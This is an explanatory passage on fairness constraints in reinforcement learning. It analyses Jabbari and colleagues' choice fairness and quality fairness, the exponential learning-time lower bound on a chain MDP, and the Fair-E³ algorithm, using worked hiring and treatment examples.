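Jabbari and colleagues write that a firm hiring under quality fairness has to learn about different populations "to statistical confidence" before it targets one of them. They consider this an improvement on current practice, in which firms know much less about applicants from under-represented groups.

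### Keeping only near-best actions

The other two observations concern a restricted MDP. It has the same states, rewards and transitions as the original, but in each state it leaves out every action whose Q* is more than Δ below that of the best action. In the three-action example with Δ = 0.2, it keeps A and B and leaves out C.

Any policy in the restricted MDP is quality fair in the original one. To violate quality fairness, the agent would have to favour an action that is more than Δ worse than another. Such an action is also more than Δ worse than the best one, so the restricted MDP excludes it.

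*A policy that is optimal in the restricted MDP is also optimal in the original one.* The restriction never removes a best action, so every policy that was optimal in the original MDP is still available and earns the same reward. Removing other actions cannot raise the highest achievable value, so that value is the same in both MDPs. A policy that achieves it in the restricted MDP therefore also achieves it in the original.

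A designer can therefore satisfy quality fairness by discarding the actions that are clearly worse and planning for any goal among those that remain. The goal need not be reward. For example, the agent could try to reach states it has rarely visited.

However, the restricted MDP does not contain all the quality-fair policies. Choosing uniformly at random among the original actions is quality fair, even though it sometimes selects actions that the restriction removes. The statement in the 2016 draft that fair policies "can only select amongst these actions" is therefore incorrect, and the published version omits it.

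The restriction doesn't guarantee choice fairness either, because the policy that always takes B stays within the restricted MDP but fails choice fairness by a wide margin.

### Δ as a probability

Under choice fairness, the worst of k actions can have a higher probability than all the others. Call its probability x. Each of the other k−1 actions must then have a probability of at least x−Δ. Since all the probabilities sum to 1,

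x + (k−1)(x−Δ) ≤ 1, and therefore x ≤ 1/k + Δ(k−1)/k

With ten actions and Δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.19, which leaves 0.09 for each of the others. Over a thousand decisions, the agent would choose the worst action about 190 times and each better one about 90 times. (In their proofs, Jabbari and colleagues use a simpler and slightly looser limit. For two actions it is 1/2 + Δ, instead of 1/2 + Δ/2.)

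This formula doesn't depend on the actions' values. In the three-action example with Δ = 0.2, the limit on C is 0.47, and it would be the same if C were worth nothing. The agent is allowed to favour C in every round even if it knows that C is the worst action.

The number of actions matters a great deal, because Δ is an absolute difference and probabilities get smaller as the options multiply. For Δ = 0.1:

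| Number of actions | Highest probability of the worst | Probability of each other action | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.109 | 0.009 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 0.1009 | 0.0009 | 112 |

With many actions, the agent can even exclude the best ones. Suppose a college has 100 applicants for one place and Δ is 0.1. The college could admit each of the ten weakest applicants with probability 0.1 and give the other ninety no chance. No applicant's probability exceeds another's by more than 0.1, so this satisfies choice fairness.

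A designer therefore has to choose Δ based on the number of options, k, because Δ is a tight limit only if it is small compared with 1/k. For the college, Δ = 0.001 would cap the weakest applicant's probability at about 0.011 when every other applicant had just under 0.010.

### Δ as an amount of reward

Under quality fairness, the limits on action probabilities change in jumps as Δ varies. The table shows the highest probability each rule allows for action C when A, B and C are worth 10.0, 9.9 and 7.0.

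| Δ | Choice fairness | Quality fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 2.95 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The limit under choice fairness rises steadily until Δ reaches 1, where the rule no longer constrains anything. Under quality fairness, the limit on C stays the same until Δ reaches 2.9, the difference between B and C. The agent may then favour C over B but not over A, so C can have a probability of up to 1/2, with the other 1/2 on A. When Δ reaches 3.0, C is no longer constrained.

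The same jump occurs if Δ stays fixed and the value of an action changes. Suppose Δ is 0.2 and there are only two actions, the better of which is worth 10.0. If the other is worth 9.80, the agent may choose it every time. If it is worth 9.79, the agent may choose it at most half the time. The same limit applies if it is worth 9.0 or nothing, because the rule does not depend on how far the gap in value exceeds Δ.

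Two actions can also each be within Δ of a third without being within Δ of each other. Take three actions worth 10.0, 9.85 and 9.7, again with Δ = 0.2. Only the first and last differ by more than Δ, so the rule only requires that the last be no more likely than the first. An agent could choose each of these two half the time and never choose the middle one, even though the middle one is better than the last.

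Δ is also hard to interpret without knowing how rewards are scaled. Jabbari and colleagues scale all rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and Δ has to be on the same scale. If a lender's profit on a loan ranges from 0 to 1,000 dollars, a Δ of 0.2 stands for 200 dollars of discounted profit. Choice fairness does not depend on the reward scale, since changing the currency does not change any probabilities.

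The same loss of reward can also be trivial in one state and serious in another. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2020), a paper on software that suggests several treatments to a doctor, rejects a constant margin for this reason. Healthy patients are in high-value states and sick patients in low-value ones, so a recommendation should be near-optimal relative to what is achievable for that patient. If the best achievable value is 10 for one patient and 0.5 for another, a Δ of 0.2 is a loss of 2 percent for the first and 40 percent for the second.

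### The same Δ at different discount factors

Long-term values can be as high as the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), so a Δ of 0.2 is 2 percent of the possible range at γ = 0.9 and 0.2 percent at γ = 0.99. Whether a higher γ makes the rule stricter depends on how long the effects of a choice last.

Some mistakes can be corrected with little loss. If the firm that recruits for ever from a university or a technical college chooses the university once while the college is weak, it reduces the long-term value by 0.5γ − 0.2, which is 0.25 at γ = 0.9 and 0.295 at γ = 0.99. The loss hardly changes because the choice only delays the improvement by a year. A tolerance of 0.27 would narrowly allow the firm to favour the university at the lower discount factor and narrowly forbid it at the higher one.

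Other mistakes are permanent. Suppose a single choice determines whether every later year brings a reward of 0.6 or 0.5. The difference in long-term value is 0.1γ/(1−γ), which is 0.9 at γ = 0.9 and 9.9 at γ = 0.99. A tolerance of 1 would therefore let the agent make the worse choice at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.99.

Increasing Δ in proportion to 1/(1−γ) would keep it at the same share of the range, but it would make the rule too lax about temporary effects. If Δ is 0.2 at γ = 0.9, it would be 2 at γ = 0.99. At that discount factor, the firm can lose at most about 0.8 with one choice, by leaving a strong college for the university, so the rule would permit any choice in both states. No single way of adjusting Δ to γ suits both temporary and permanent effects.

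### Small losses that add up

Q* assumes that the agent behaves optimally after the current action, so it accounts for only one departure from optimal behaviour. Quality fairness applies the same test in every round, and an agent can pass it each time without ever returning to optimal behaviour.

At γ = 0.9, the firm gives up 0.25 each time it chooses the university while the college is weak. With Δ = 0.25, it is allowed to do so every year, which lowers its discounted total from 8.5 to 6, a loss of 2.5, or ten times Δ.

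If a policy loses Δ at every step, the discounted sum of these losses is

Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1−γ)

The same bound follows from the performance difference lemma, a standard result that compares the total rewards of two policies. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, credits it to Kakade and Langford (2002). When one of the policies is optimal, the lemma becomes

V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = (1/(1−γ)) · E[ V*(s) − Q*(s, a) ]

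where V^π(s₀) is the discounted reward that policy π collects from the starting state s₀. The expectation is over the states s that π visits, with earlier visits weighted more heavily, and over the actions a that it takes there. The expression in square brackets is what a single action gives up. In the restricted MDP this is never more than Δ, so the total loss is at most Δ/(1−γ). The firm's loss of 0.25/(1−0.9) = 2.5 reaches this limit exactly.

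The bound does not apply to every quality-fair policy. An agent that chooses actions uniformly at random is also quality fair, but in the three-action example it gives up 1.03 per choice on average, about five times the Δ of 0.2.

Discounting can also hide how much an agent loses in the end. Suppose a project gives no reward for 22 years and then a reward of 1 every year forever. At γ = 0.9, starting it now is worth about 0.98, and postponing it by a year lowers that value by slightly less than 0.1. With Δ = 0.1, an agent may therefore postpone the project every year and never start it. Its discounted loss is about 0.98, within the bound of 1. But from the 23rd year on, it receives nothing, while an agent that started immediately would receive 1 every year, the highest reward possible.

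To keep the total discounted loss below some amount, a designer can restrict the agent to actions whose value is within (1−γ) times that amount of the best action's value. Limiting the firm's loss to 0.25 would require a tolerance of 0.025 for each choice, which would rule out the university while the college is weak. This is safe but often stricter than necessary, since it covers the case where every step incurs the worst possible loss.

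The alternative is to work out the total loss directly. Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, did this for systems that offer a doctor a set of acceptable treatments in each state. Because the doctor may choose any of them, Fard and Pineau value each set by the worst sequence of choices it allows:

Q^Π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ min Q^Π(s′, a′) ]

Here Π is the collection of sets, and the minimum is over the actions a′ that Π allows in the next state s′. This is the Bellman equation with a minimum in place of the maximum, so an ordinary planning algorithm can solve it by reversing the sign of every reward and finding the best policy.

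For the firm, the restricted MDP with Δ = 0.25 allows both pools while the college is weak and only the college once it is strong. Starting from a weak college, the worst sequence is to choose the university forever, which gives a value of 6, while the best sequence gives 8.5. The restricted MDP guarantees that the best sequence is still available but does not rule out the worst.

Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, require each set of recommended actions to keep the total loss within the limit for any sequence of choices, in every model of the MDP that the designer considers plausible. They contrast this with Marrero's earlier work on treating high blood pressure, which tested each alternative treatment at a single decision and assumed that the doctor followed a reference policy afterwards. Like quality fairness, that test does not account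 for a doctor who departs from the reference policy repeatedly.

In a case study of about 32 million adults with more than one admissible treatment for high blood pressure, Song and Marrero set the limit at 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, or about 11 days in full health. They could offer alternatives to 93.6 percent of these patients. The worst sequences of choices within the approved sets reduced quality-adjusted life-years by an average of 0.0067, or about two and a half days.

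Checking a limit on the whole sequence can be much harder than comparing Q* values one state at a time. Song and Marrero prove that finding a model that violates the limit is NP-hard when the rewards and transition probabilities of different actions can vary independently, even if only one action is allowed in each state. No known method is fast in all cases, so they compute upper bounds on the loss and add an action to a set only if the bound stays within the limit.

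## Why does choice fairness leave learning exponentially slow?

In a bandit problem with k arms, a learner that must choose uniformly still tries each arm about once every k rounds, so it eventually gathers enough data to stop choosing uniformly. In an MDP, a learner that chooses uniformly may almost never reach the state where it could gather the data it needs. Jabbari and colleagues use a small MDP of this kind to prove that both exact fairness and choice fairness can make learning exponentially slow.

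### A chain whose last reward is unknown

The MDP is a row of n states, s₁ to sₙ, usually called a chain (unrelated to the chained arms of FairBandits). In every state, the agent can move right to the next state or left back to s₁. Moving right from sₙ keeps it in sₙ. Every state before the last gives a reward of 0.5 per step. The last state also gives 0.5 in one version, the "flat chain", and gives 1 in the other, the "prize chain".

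A firm would face a similar problem if a technical college could overtake its rivals only after the firm had recruited there for 20 years in a row, and lost all its progress whenever the firm skipped a year. Until the twentieth year, the firm's results would not show whether the recruiting was going to succeed.

On the flat chain, every action in every state has a long-term value of 0.5/(1−γ), which is 5 at γ = 0.9. On the prize chain, the best plan is always to move right, and a state that is d moves from the end has the value

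V* = (1 + γᵈ) / (2(1−γ))

With 21 states and γ = 0.9, the optimal value is 5.61 at the start, 9.5 in the second-last state and 10 in the last. Moving left from the second-last state would lose 3.95 in discounted reward.

### The proof for exact fairness

Jabbari and colleagues run the same fair algorithm on both chains with the same random numbers, a device called a coupling. The argument has four steps:

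1. Until the agent reaches sₙ, it sees the same states and the same rewards of 0.5 on both chains. Its probabilities depend only on the current state and the history, so it makes the same moves on both.
2. On the flat chain, left and right are equally good everywhere. Exact fairness requires the agent to choose each with probability 1/2, except in the small share of runs (at most δ) in which the guarantee fails.
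3. The agent must therefore also choose each with probability 1/2 on the prize chain until it reaches sₙ, even though right is the better action in every state there.
4. To get from s₁ to sₙ, it needs n−1 moves to the right in a row. Any given series of n−1 moves goes right throughout with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

The expected waiting time follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability of moving right and E(m) the expected number of steps until the agent has made m such moves in a row. After m−1 in a row, the agent takes one more step. With probability p it is finished, and otherwise it starts again from nothing. So E(m) = E(m−1) + 1 + (1−p)E(m), which gives E(m) = (E(m−1) + 1)/p. Starting from E(0) = 0, this adds up to

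E(m) = (p⁻ᵐ − 1) / (1−p)

For 21 states, the agent needs 20 moves, and at p = 1/2 the expected time is about 2.1 million steps. If the agent makes one decision a year, as the recruiting firm does, even 10 moves would take about 2,000 years.

While it waits, the agent spends about half its time in s₁ and a quarter in s₂. With 21 states and γ = 0.9, the states it visits have an average V* of about 5.7, compared with 10 for the optimal policy. The shortfall of 4.3 exceeds the 2.5 that the near-optimality test allows at ε = 1/8.

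### What the theorem states

By Theorem 3 of the published paper (Theorem 4 in the 2016 draft), an exactly fair algorithm needs on the order of kⁿ steps to become ε-optimal, where k is the number of actions. This holds for any δ below 1/4, γ above 1/2 and ε below 1/8. For more than two actions, the chain has one action that moves right and k−1 that lead back to the start, so uniform play moves right with probability 1/k. With three actions, 20 rightward moves in a row take about 5.2 billion steps.

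The formal proof needs more than the waiting time for sₙ, because states near the end also have high values. Jabbari and colleagues therefore show that the agent is unlikely to get near the end. They consider a run of 2^(n−2f) steps, where f is 1/(1−γ^(1/3)) rounded up. The chance that the agent enters the last f states during that run is at most about 2^(−f). In all other states, V* is close to its minimum, so the agent fails the test.

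At γ = 0.9, f is 29 and the bound is 2^(n−58) steps. The proof as written assumes that n is at least 100f², so it covers only chains of 84,100 states or more. But the formula for E(m) holds for chains of any length, and the waiting time doubles with each extra state even on a short chain.

The limit on δ matters because the fairness rule allows an agent to fail with probability δ. An agent could decide at the outset, with probability δ, to move right every time and still satisfy the rule. The proof allows for this by assigning the highest possible value to all such runs. When δ is below 1/4, these runs are too rare to make the agent ε-optimal.

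Step 2 uses only the part of the rule that concerns ties, so a rule that only required equal probabilities for equally good actions would cause the same delay. Quality fairness puts no limit on tied actions. The tie occurs on the flat chain, where every policy earns 0.5 a step and the agent's choices don't affect its reward. The agent loses reward only on the prize chain, where it has to play uniformly because it can't yet tell that it isn't on the flat one. But if left and right stand for two groups of equally good applicants, the requirement protects someone on the flat chain too, because an agent that always moved right would exclude one group.

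### What a tolerance of Δ changes

The same coupling works for choice fairness. On the flat chain, where the two actions are equally good, the agent may now move right with probability up to (1+Δ)/2. The same limit holds on the prize chain until the agent reaches sₙ.

Jabbari and colleagues use a looser limit of 1/2 + Δ. At Δ = 0.2, this limit is 0.7 instead of 0.6, and the expected time for 20 moves is about 4,200 steps instead of 68,000. Their theorem still holds, because the looser limit underestimates the time a choice-fair agent needs.

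Theorem 4 of the published paper (Theorem 5 in the draft) has the same conditions as the theorem for exact fairness, with Δ also below 1/4. It shows that a choice-fair algorithm needs on the order of

( k / (1+kΔ) )ⁿ

steps. With the exact limit for two actions, the expected times are:

| Moves right in a row | Exact fairness (p = 0.5) | Δ = 0.1 (p = 0.55) | Δ = 0.2 (p = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,046 | 875 | 411 |
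| 20 | 2.1 million | 346,000 | 68,000 |
| 40 | 2.2 trillion | 54 billion | 1.9 billion |

At one step a second, 20 moves would take 24 days under exact fairness, four days with Δ = 0.1 and 19 hours with Δ = 0.2. For 40 moves, the times would rise to about 70,000 years, 1,700 years and 59 years.

Each extra state multiplies the waiting time by about 1/p, which is 2 under exact fairness, 1.82 with Δ = 0.1 and 1.67 with Δ = 0.2. The tolerance lowers the base of the exponential, but n stays in the exponent. A chain of 27 moves with Δ = 0.2 takes 2.4 million steps, more than a chain of 20 moves under exact fairness, so this tolerance lets the agent cover about seven more states in the same time.

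These figures also assume that, in every state, the agent favors the action that leads forward. In a state it has never visited, it doesn't yet know which action that is, so a real choice-fair learner would be slower.

To avoid exponential growth, Δ would have to approach 1 as the chain gets longer. With Δ = 0.9, the agent can move right with probability 0.95 and needs only about 36 steps to make 20 moves in a row. Making 40 moves in a row in about 70 steps requires Δ = 0.95. But even a Δ of 0.9 lets the agent choose one of two equally good actions 95 percent of the time, so the fairness rule barely constrains it.

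With more actions, the same Δ makes a larger difference. The limit on the forward action is then (1+(k−1)Δ)/k, so each extra state multiplies the waiting time by roughly the following factor:

| Number of actions | Exact fairness | Δ = 0.1 | Δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 |

Under exact fairness, the factor grows without limit as actions are added, while choice fairness keeps it from exceeding 1/Δ. Even so, the factor is far larger for 100 actions with Δ = 0.1 than for two actions under exact fairness.

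### How an unconstrained learner crosses the chain

An agent without a fairness rule can explore the chain methodically. Suppose it knows that each action always has the same effect in a given state, but not what that effect is. It tries left in s₁, moves right to s₂, tries left there, walks back to s₂ and on to s₃, and so on. When it reaches sₙ, it has tried both actions in every earlier state and taken (n−1)(n+2)/2 steps. That is 230 steps for 21 states and 860 for 41, compared with 2.1 million and 2.2 trillion for the exactly fair agent.

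Established algorithms have similar guarantees. According to *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023), the optimistic algorithm R-MAX needs at most S × A × T steps in a task without randomness, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the length of an attempt. For 21 states, two actions and attempts of 20 steps, the limit is 840 steps.

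Randomness slows learning, but the time remains polynomial. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an optimistic algorithm that needs SAH³/ε² attempts of H steps each, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case. Doubling both the number of states S and the attempt length H multiplies this bound by 16, whereas going from 20 moves to 40 on the chain multiplies the exactly fair agent's waiting time by about a million.

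All these learners break the fairness rule on the flat chain because they pick one of two equally good actions with probability 1. Jabbari's thesis, *Fairness And Feedback In Learning And Games* (2019), contrasts the usual optimism with fairness, which generally requires "uniformity in the face of uncertainty". On the chain, choosing uniformly prevents the agent from resolving the uncertainty that made uniform choice necessary.

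### How typical is the chain?

Exploration researchers already used such chains to show the weakness of random play. In the "combination lock" of *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), one action advances the agent and the other ends the attempt, so an agent that acts at random almost never learns the correct sequence. A designer can normally switch to another method for such a problem, but exact fairness removes that option.

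Jabbari's thesis concludes that the fairness constraint "makes efficient learning impossible". This is correct for a guarantee that has to hold in every MDP, but a fair agent may still learn quickly in particular MDPs. An agent can play uniformly until it has enough data to rank the actions. This is fair in every MDP, and how long it takes depends on how soon uniform play visits the states that matter.

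The chain is slow because one wrong move sends the agent back to the start. If left took the agent back by only one state, uniform play would cover the same 20 moves in an expected 420 steps. A one-state setback is probably closer to most hiring, since a firm that skips a year of recruiting at a college would more often lose some of the college's goodwill than all of it.

Liu and Brunskill (2018) turn this into a general condition in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*. Random play explores in polynomial time if every action that leads from one state to another has a counterpart that leads back with the same probability. Most simulated grids that an agent walks through meet this condition, and the video game Pong meets it approximately. In Montezuma's Revenge, which is notoriously hard for learning agents, the player returns to the starting point after each death, much as on the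 chain.

The condition requires a balance between ways forward and ways back, which small setbacks alone do not ensure. Suppose the agent has three actions, one that moves it forward by one state and two that move it back by one. Uniform play then drifts backwards, and the expected time for 20 states rises from 420 steps to 6.3 million. An environment where no single mistake is disastrous can therefore still be exponentially slow for a fair agent if most of the available actions move it back slightly.

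Evidence from standard test problems is more encouraging. Laidlaw and colleagues examined 155 video games and grid puzzles, none of which involve randomness. In about two-thirds of them, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action that would be best if it played randomly from then on. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends this work to problems with randomness and again finds that random exploration is often enough.

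The prize chain has the same property, since moving right is the better action even for an agent that will play randomly afterwards. But on a long chain, moving right makes only a tiny difference, and the agent would need exponentially many attempts to detect that difference. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also count the random attempts an agent needs to identify the best action. By this measure, most of their test problems are much easier than the worst case.

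Problems with rare rewards are the most likely to resemble the chain. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) calls a similar chain "very representative" of them, because an agent that has never seen a reward has nothing to guide its exploration. Decisions about people can be like this when the payoff comes only after a long commitment, as with the college that needs 20 years of support.

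Test results for random exploration also understate how much data exact and choice fairness require. The agents in these studies can switch to the action that looks best at any time, but a fair agent must first be confident that this action really is better. Gaining that confidence takes about a hundred times as much data if the difference in value is 0.01 instead of 0.1, even when the agent can easily reach every state.

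## How can an agent learn faster while keeping quality fairness?

Quality fairness lets an agent choose freely between actions whose long-term values are within Δ of each other, and the agent can use this freedom to explore. Jabbari and colleagues used this idea in Fair-E³, a modification of Kearns and Singh's exploration algorithm E³. They proved that for a fixed discount factor, Fair-E³'s learning time is polynomial in the number of states. Later algorithms such as R-MAX learn faster than E³, but their optimism often violates fairness.

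### How E³ works

E³ divides states into known and unknown. In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there, which Kearns and Singh call balanced wandering. A state becomes known once the agent has tried every action in it often enough to estimate the rewards and transition probabilities accurately. Each step of balanced wandering adds a visit to an unknown state, so some state soon becomes known. If there are four states and each becomes known after 100 visits, at least one is known after 397 such steps and all four after 400.

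In a known state, the agent plans with a partial model. The model contains the known states and one extra state, s₀, which stands for all the unknown ones and has no way out. The agent solves two planning problems:

- For exploitation, s₀ pays nothing, so the best plan collects reward in the known states.
- For exploration, only s₀ pays, so the best plan is the one most likely to reach an unknown state.

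Kearns and Singh's "Explore or Exploit Lemma" guarantees that at least one of these plans is useful. Over the next T steps, some of the paths an optimal policy might take stay among the known states, and the agent can copy those. If copying them earns within β of the optimal return, the agent has a good exploitation plan. If not, the paths that leave the known states must contribute more than β to the optimal return. No path can earn more than 1/(1−γ), so the optimal policy must leave the known states with probability above β(1−γ). For β = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 0.01, so the agent needs at most about 100 attempts on average to reach an unknown state.

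### Where E³ breaks fairness

Balanced wandering breaks the rule almost immediately, because the agent takes one action with probability 1 before it has any evidence that the others aren't much better. The exploration plan can break it too, since it ignores rewards.

To see how, extend the example of the firm that recruits from a university or a technical college. The firm can now also launch a joint course with the college. If the college is strong, the course succeeds and yields 0.95 a year for as long as the firm continues it. If the college is weak, the course fails, and the firm gets nothing that year or the next, after which the college is weak again. At γ = 0.9, the long-term values are:

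| State of the college | Action | Reward this year | Next state | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weak | university | 0.60 | weak | 8.33 |
| weak | college | 0.40 | strong | 8.59 |
| weak | joint course | 0 | course failed | 6.96 |
| strong | university | 0.60 | weak | 8.33 |
| strong | college | 0.90 | strong | 9.09 |
| strong | joint course | 0.55 | course running | 9.10 |

Suppose the agent knows the weak and strong states but not the two states that follow a joint course. From a weak college, the quickest way to reach an unknown state is to launch a course that will fail. E³'s exploration plan chooses this action with probability 1, although it is worth 1.63 less than recruiting from the college. With Δ = 0.2, this violates quality fairness.

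E³ also doesn't collect the data it needs to avoid the violation. In a known state, the agent knows that a joint course with a weak college brings no reward this year and leads to a failed course. It doesn't know what happens after that, so it can't tell what the action is worth in the long run.

### The steps of Fair-E³

Fair-E³ keeps the division into known and unknown states but changes what the agent does in each:

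1. In an unknown state, choose uniformly at random among all actions for the next H steps, where H is the horizon time log(ε(1−γ))/log γ.
2. Treat a state as known only after starting enough of these random trajectories from it to estimate the rewards, the transition probabilities and the long-term value Q* of every action.
3. In a known state, build the exploitation and exploration models as in E³, but remove from both every action that is not close to the best in its state.
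4. Find the best escape plan among the remaining actions, and calculate the probability that it reaches an unknown state within 2T* steps. If this is high enough, follow the plan. Otherwise, follow the best remaining exploitation plan for T* steps.
5. On reaching an unknown state, drop the plan and go back to step 1.

T*, the mixing time of the optimal policy, is the number of steps the policy needs, from any starting state, before its distribution over states is close to its long-run distribution. An agent that doesn't know T* can run the algorithm with T* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the total time remains polynomial in the true T*. The agent estimates the escape probability by simulating the plan on its own model, so this check requires no real decisions.

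The fairness proof starts from the fact that uniform play is always fair, so the random trajectories are fair even when they pass through known states. The plans use only near-best actions, and any policy limited to such actions is quality fair. The guarantee fails only if some of the estimates are badly wrong, which happens with probability at most δ.

The restriction in step 3 has to use the long-term values that the agent estimated for the full MDP from its random trajectories. The exploration model's values measure how well actions lead to unknown states, so restricting actions by those values would not make the plan fair.

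Jabbari and colleagues estimate values to within Δ/2 and keep actions whose estimates are within Δ of the highest estimate. But a kept action could be as much as 2Δ worse than the best action, if its own estimate is Δ/2 too high and the best action's is Δ/2 too low. If the agent instead estimates values to within Δ/4 and keeps actions within Δ/2 of the highest estimate, it keeps every best action, and every other action it keeps is at most Δ worse. This changes the learning time only by a constant factor.

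### Following the agent through an example

Suppose the firm's college is weak, Δ is 0.2, and the agent's estimates for the two known states are exact. In the weak state, only recruiting from the college is within 0.2 of the best action. In the strong state, recruiting from the college and the joint course are both within 0.2 of the best action.

In the exploitation model, a running course is worth nothing, so the best exploitation plan is to recruit from the college every year, which is worth 8.5. The best escape plan is to recruit from the college this year and launch the joint course next year. This plan takes one step longer than E³'s escape plan, but both of its actions are near-best. The agent follows it because it is certain to reach an unknown state.

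When the course is running, the agent is in an unknown state and starts a random trajectory. At ε = 0.1, it chooses uniformly among the three actions for 44 years. It then returns to the running course by the same route and starts another trajectory, and it repeats this until that state becomes known.

Now only the failed course is still unknown. No near-best action leads there from any known state, so the escape probability is zero and the agent exploits. It recruits from the college, launches the joint course and continues it, which is the optimal policy. It has no need to investigate failed courses any further. (They may become known anyway if enough random trajectories happen to end there.)

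The agent can use the same steps to move along the chain that makes exact fairness so slow, where every left move returns it to the start. With Δ = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, moving left is worse than moving right by less than Δ as long as the agent is at least 31 moves from the end. Once the agent has established this for the first state, it may move right there every time. It can then reliably reach the second state, study it, and repeat the process for later states.

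On a chain of 1,000 states, an exactly fair agent would need around 10³⁰¹ steps. Fair-E³ explores the states one at a time, using random trajectories of 44 steps however long the chain is.

### Why there is always a fair way out

The agent would get stuck if every route to the unknown states required a bad action and every plan within the known states was poor. Jabbari and colleagues rule this out with their version of the Explore or Exploit Lemma.

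Since the restriction never removes a best action, the agent can follow an optimal policy in the known states. If that policy rarely leaves those states, the agent can earn almost as much by staying there. If it often leaves, following it is a fair way to reach an unknown state. The agent doesn't need to know which policy is optimal, because the best escape plan in the restricted model is at least as likely to reach an unknown state as an optimal policy is.

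Either some fair exploitation plan comes within β of the optimum on average over T steps, or some fair escape plan has a probability above β/T of reaching an unknown state within 2T steps. The limit is 2T because the near-optimality test averages the long-term values of the states visited over T steps, and the proof covers the next T steps from each of them. With β = 0.1 and T = 50, the probability is above 0.002, so the agent may need 500 attempts of up to 100 steps each.

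The lemma as written is slightly too strong. It compares the agent with whichever policy visits the states of highest average value, and an impatient agent's restriction may exclude that policy. In the original firm, without joint courses, always recruiting from the college gives the best average. But at γ = 0.3, when the college is weak, recruiting from it is worth 0.79 and recruiting from the university is worth 0.86. A tolerance of 0.05 therefore rules out the college, and if both states are known, the agent can't escape to an unknown one. This doesn't affect the main result, because the near-optimality test compares the agent only with the policy that is optimal at the given discount factor.

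### How much data a known state needs

The stricter test for known states is where the learning time becomes exponential in the horizon. Leaving out constants, Jabbari and colleagues require k × max(m₁, m₂) random trajectories from each state, where

m₁ = k^(H+3) · n · (1/((1−γ)Δ))² · log(k/δ)

m₂ = (n/min{ε, Δ})⁴ · H⁸ · log(1/δ)

Here n is the number of states and k is the number of actions. The quantity m₁ is enough to estimate long-term values, and m₂, which is adapted from E³, is enough to estimate rewards and transition probabilities.

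The factor k^H in m₁ comes from using random actions to evaluate policies. A random trajectory shows what a policy would earn only if its actions happen to match the ones the policy would have taken. With three actions and 44 steps, the chance of a complete match is 1 in 3⁴⁴, or about 1 in 10²¹.

Each trajectory can at least serve as evidence for every policy it matches. *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 1999) develops this method for agents that may not fully observe the state. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. The firm with joint courses has four states and three actions, and therefore 81 deterministic policies, but evaluating all of them multiplies the data needed by only about log 81 = 4.4. The paper assumes that the agent can simulate the process, but Fair-E³ has no simulator, so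 it has to take these random actions in the real process.

Uniform play is fair to every option, including those that are bad for everyone involved. During a random trajectory, the firm therefore chooses the joint course a third of the time when the college is weak, even though the course is bound to fail. E³ also tries bad actions, but it can stop much sooner because its threshold is polynomial.

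The length of the trajectories should also depend on Δ. Jabbari and colleagues set it using ε, so each trajectory may leave out rewards worth up to ε. If ε is 0.1 and Δ is 0.01, the omitted rewards could be worth ten times Δ, and the agent could not reliably tell which actions are near-best. Using the smaller of ε and Δ increases the length from 44 to 66 steps at γ = 0.9, and a little more if the estimates have to be accurate to within Δ/4.

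### What Theorem 6 guarantees

Theorem 6 of the published paper holds for any ε > 0, Δ > 0, δ between 0 and 1/2, and γ from 0 up to but not including 1. It establishes that Fair-E³ satisfies quality fairness with tolerance Δ and becomes ε-optimal after

n⁵ · T* · k^(1/(1−γ)+5) / ( min{Δ⁴, ε⁴} · ε² · (1−γ)¹² )

steps, up to constants and powers of logarithms. The failure probability δ affects only the logarithms.

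The bound grows with the fifth power of the number of states, so doubling the number of states multiplies the bound by 32. It also grows polynomially with 1/ε, 1/Δ and the mixing time. (The proof's count of exploration steps appears to omit the 2T* steps that each escape attempt takes. If so, T* should be squared, which is still polynomial.) The exponent on the number of actions depends on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.9 the exponent is 15, so doubling the number of actions multiplies the bound by about 33,000.

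Jabbari and colleagues describe Fair-E³ in their abstract as a "polynomial time algorithm", which is accurate only if the discount factor γ is a constant. The running time grows exponentially with the effective horizon, which is roughly how far ahead the agent needs to look.

Even for a modest problem with ten states, two actions, a mixing time of ten steps, γ = 0.9, and ε and Δ both equal to 0.1, the formula gives about 3 × 10²⁸ steps. At a billion steps a second, that would take about a trillion years. The factor 1/(1−γ)¹² contributes 10¹² to this number, far more than the 1,024 from the exponential factor 2^(1/(1−γ)).

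Fair-E³'s guarantee is therefore better than an exactly fair agent's roughly 2ⁿ steps only when the problem is large. On a two-action chain with the same settings and a mixing time of n, the formula becomes smaller than 2ⁿ at about 116 states, where both are around 8 × 10³⁴ steps. The theorem proves that quality fairness avoids exponential growth in the number of states, but not that Fair-E³ would be usable.

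Jabbari and colleagues did not try to optimise the running time of Fair-E³. Kearns and Singh described their bounds for E³ as far too large to claim practical relevance, but they expected a practical version to do considerably better on natural problems. Fair-E³ as written seems less likely to improve in this way, because its threshold is a fixed number of trajectories that doesn't fall when the problem turns out to be easy.

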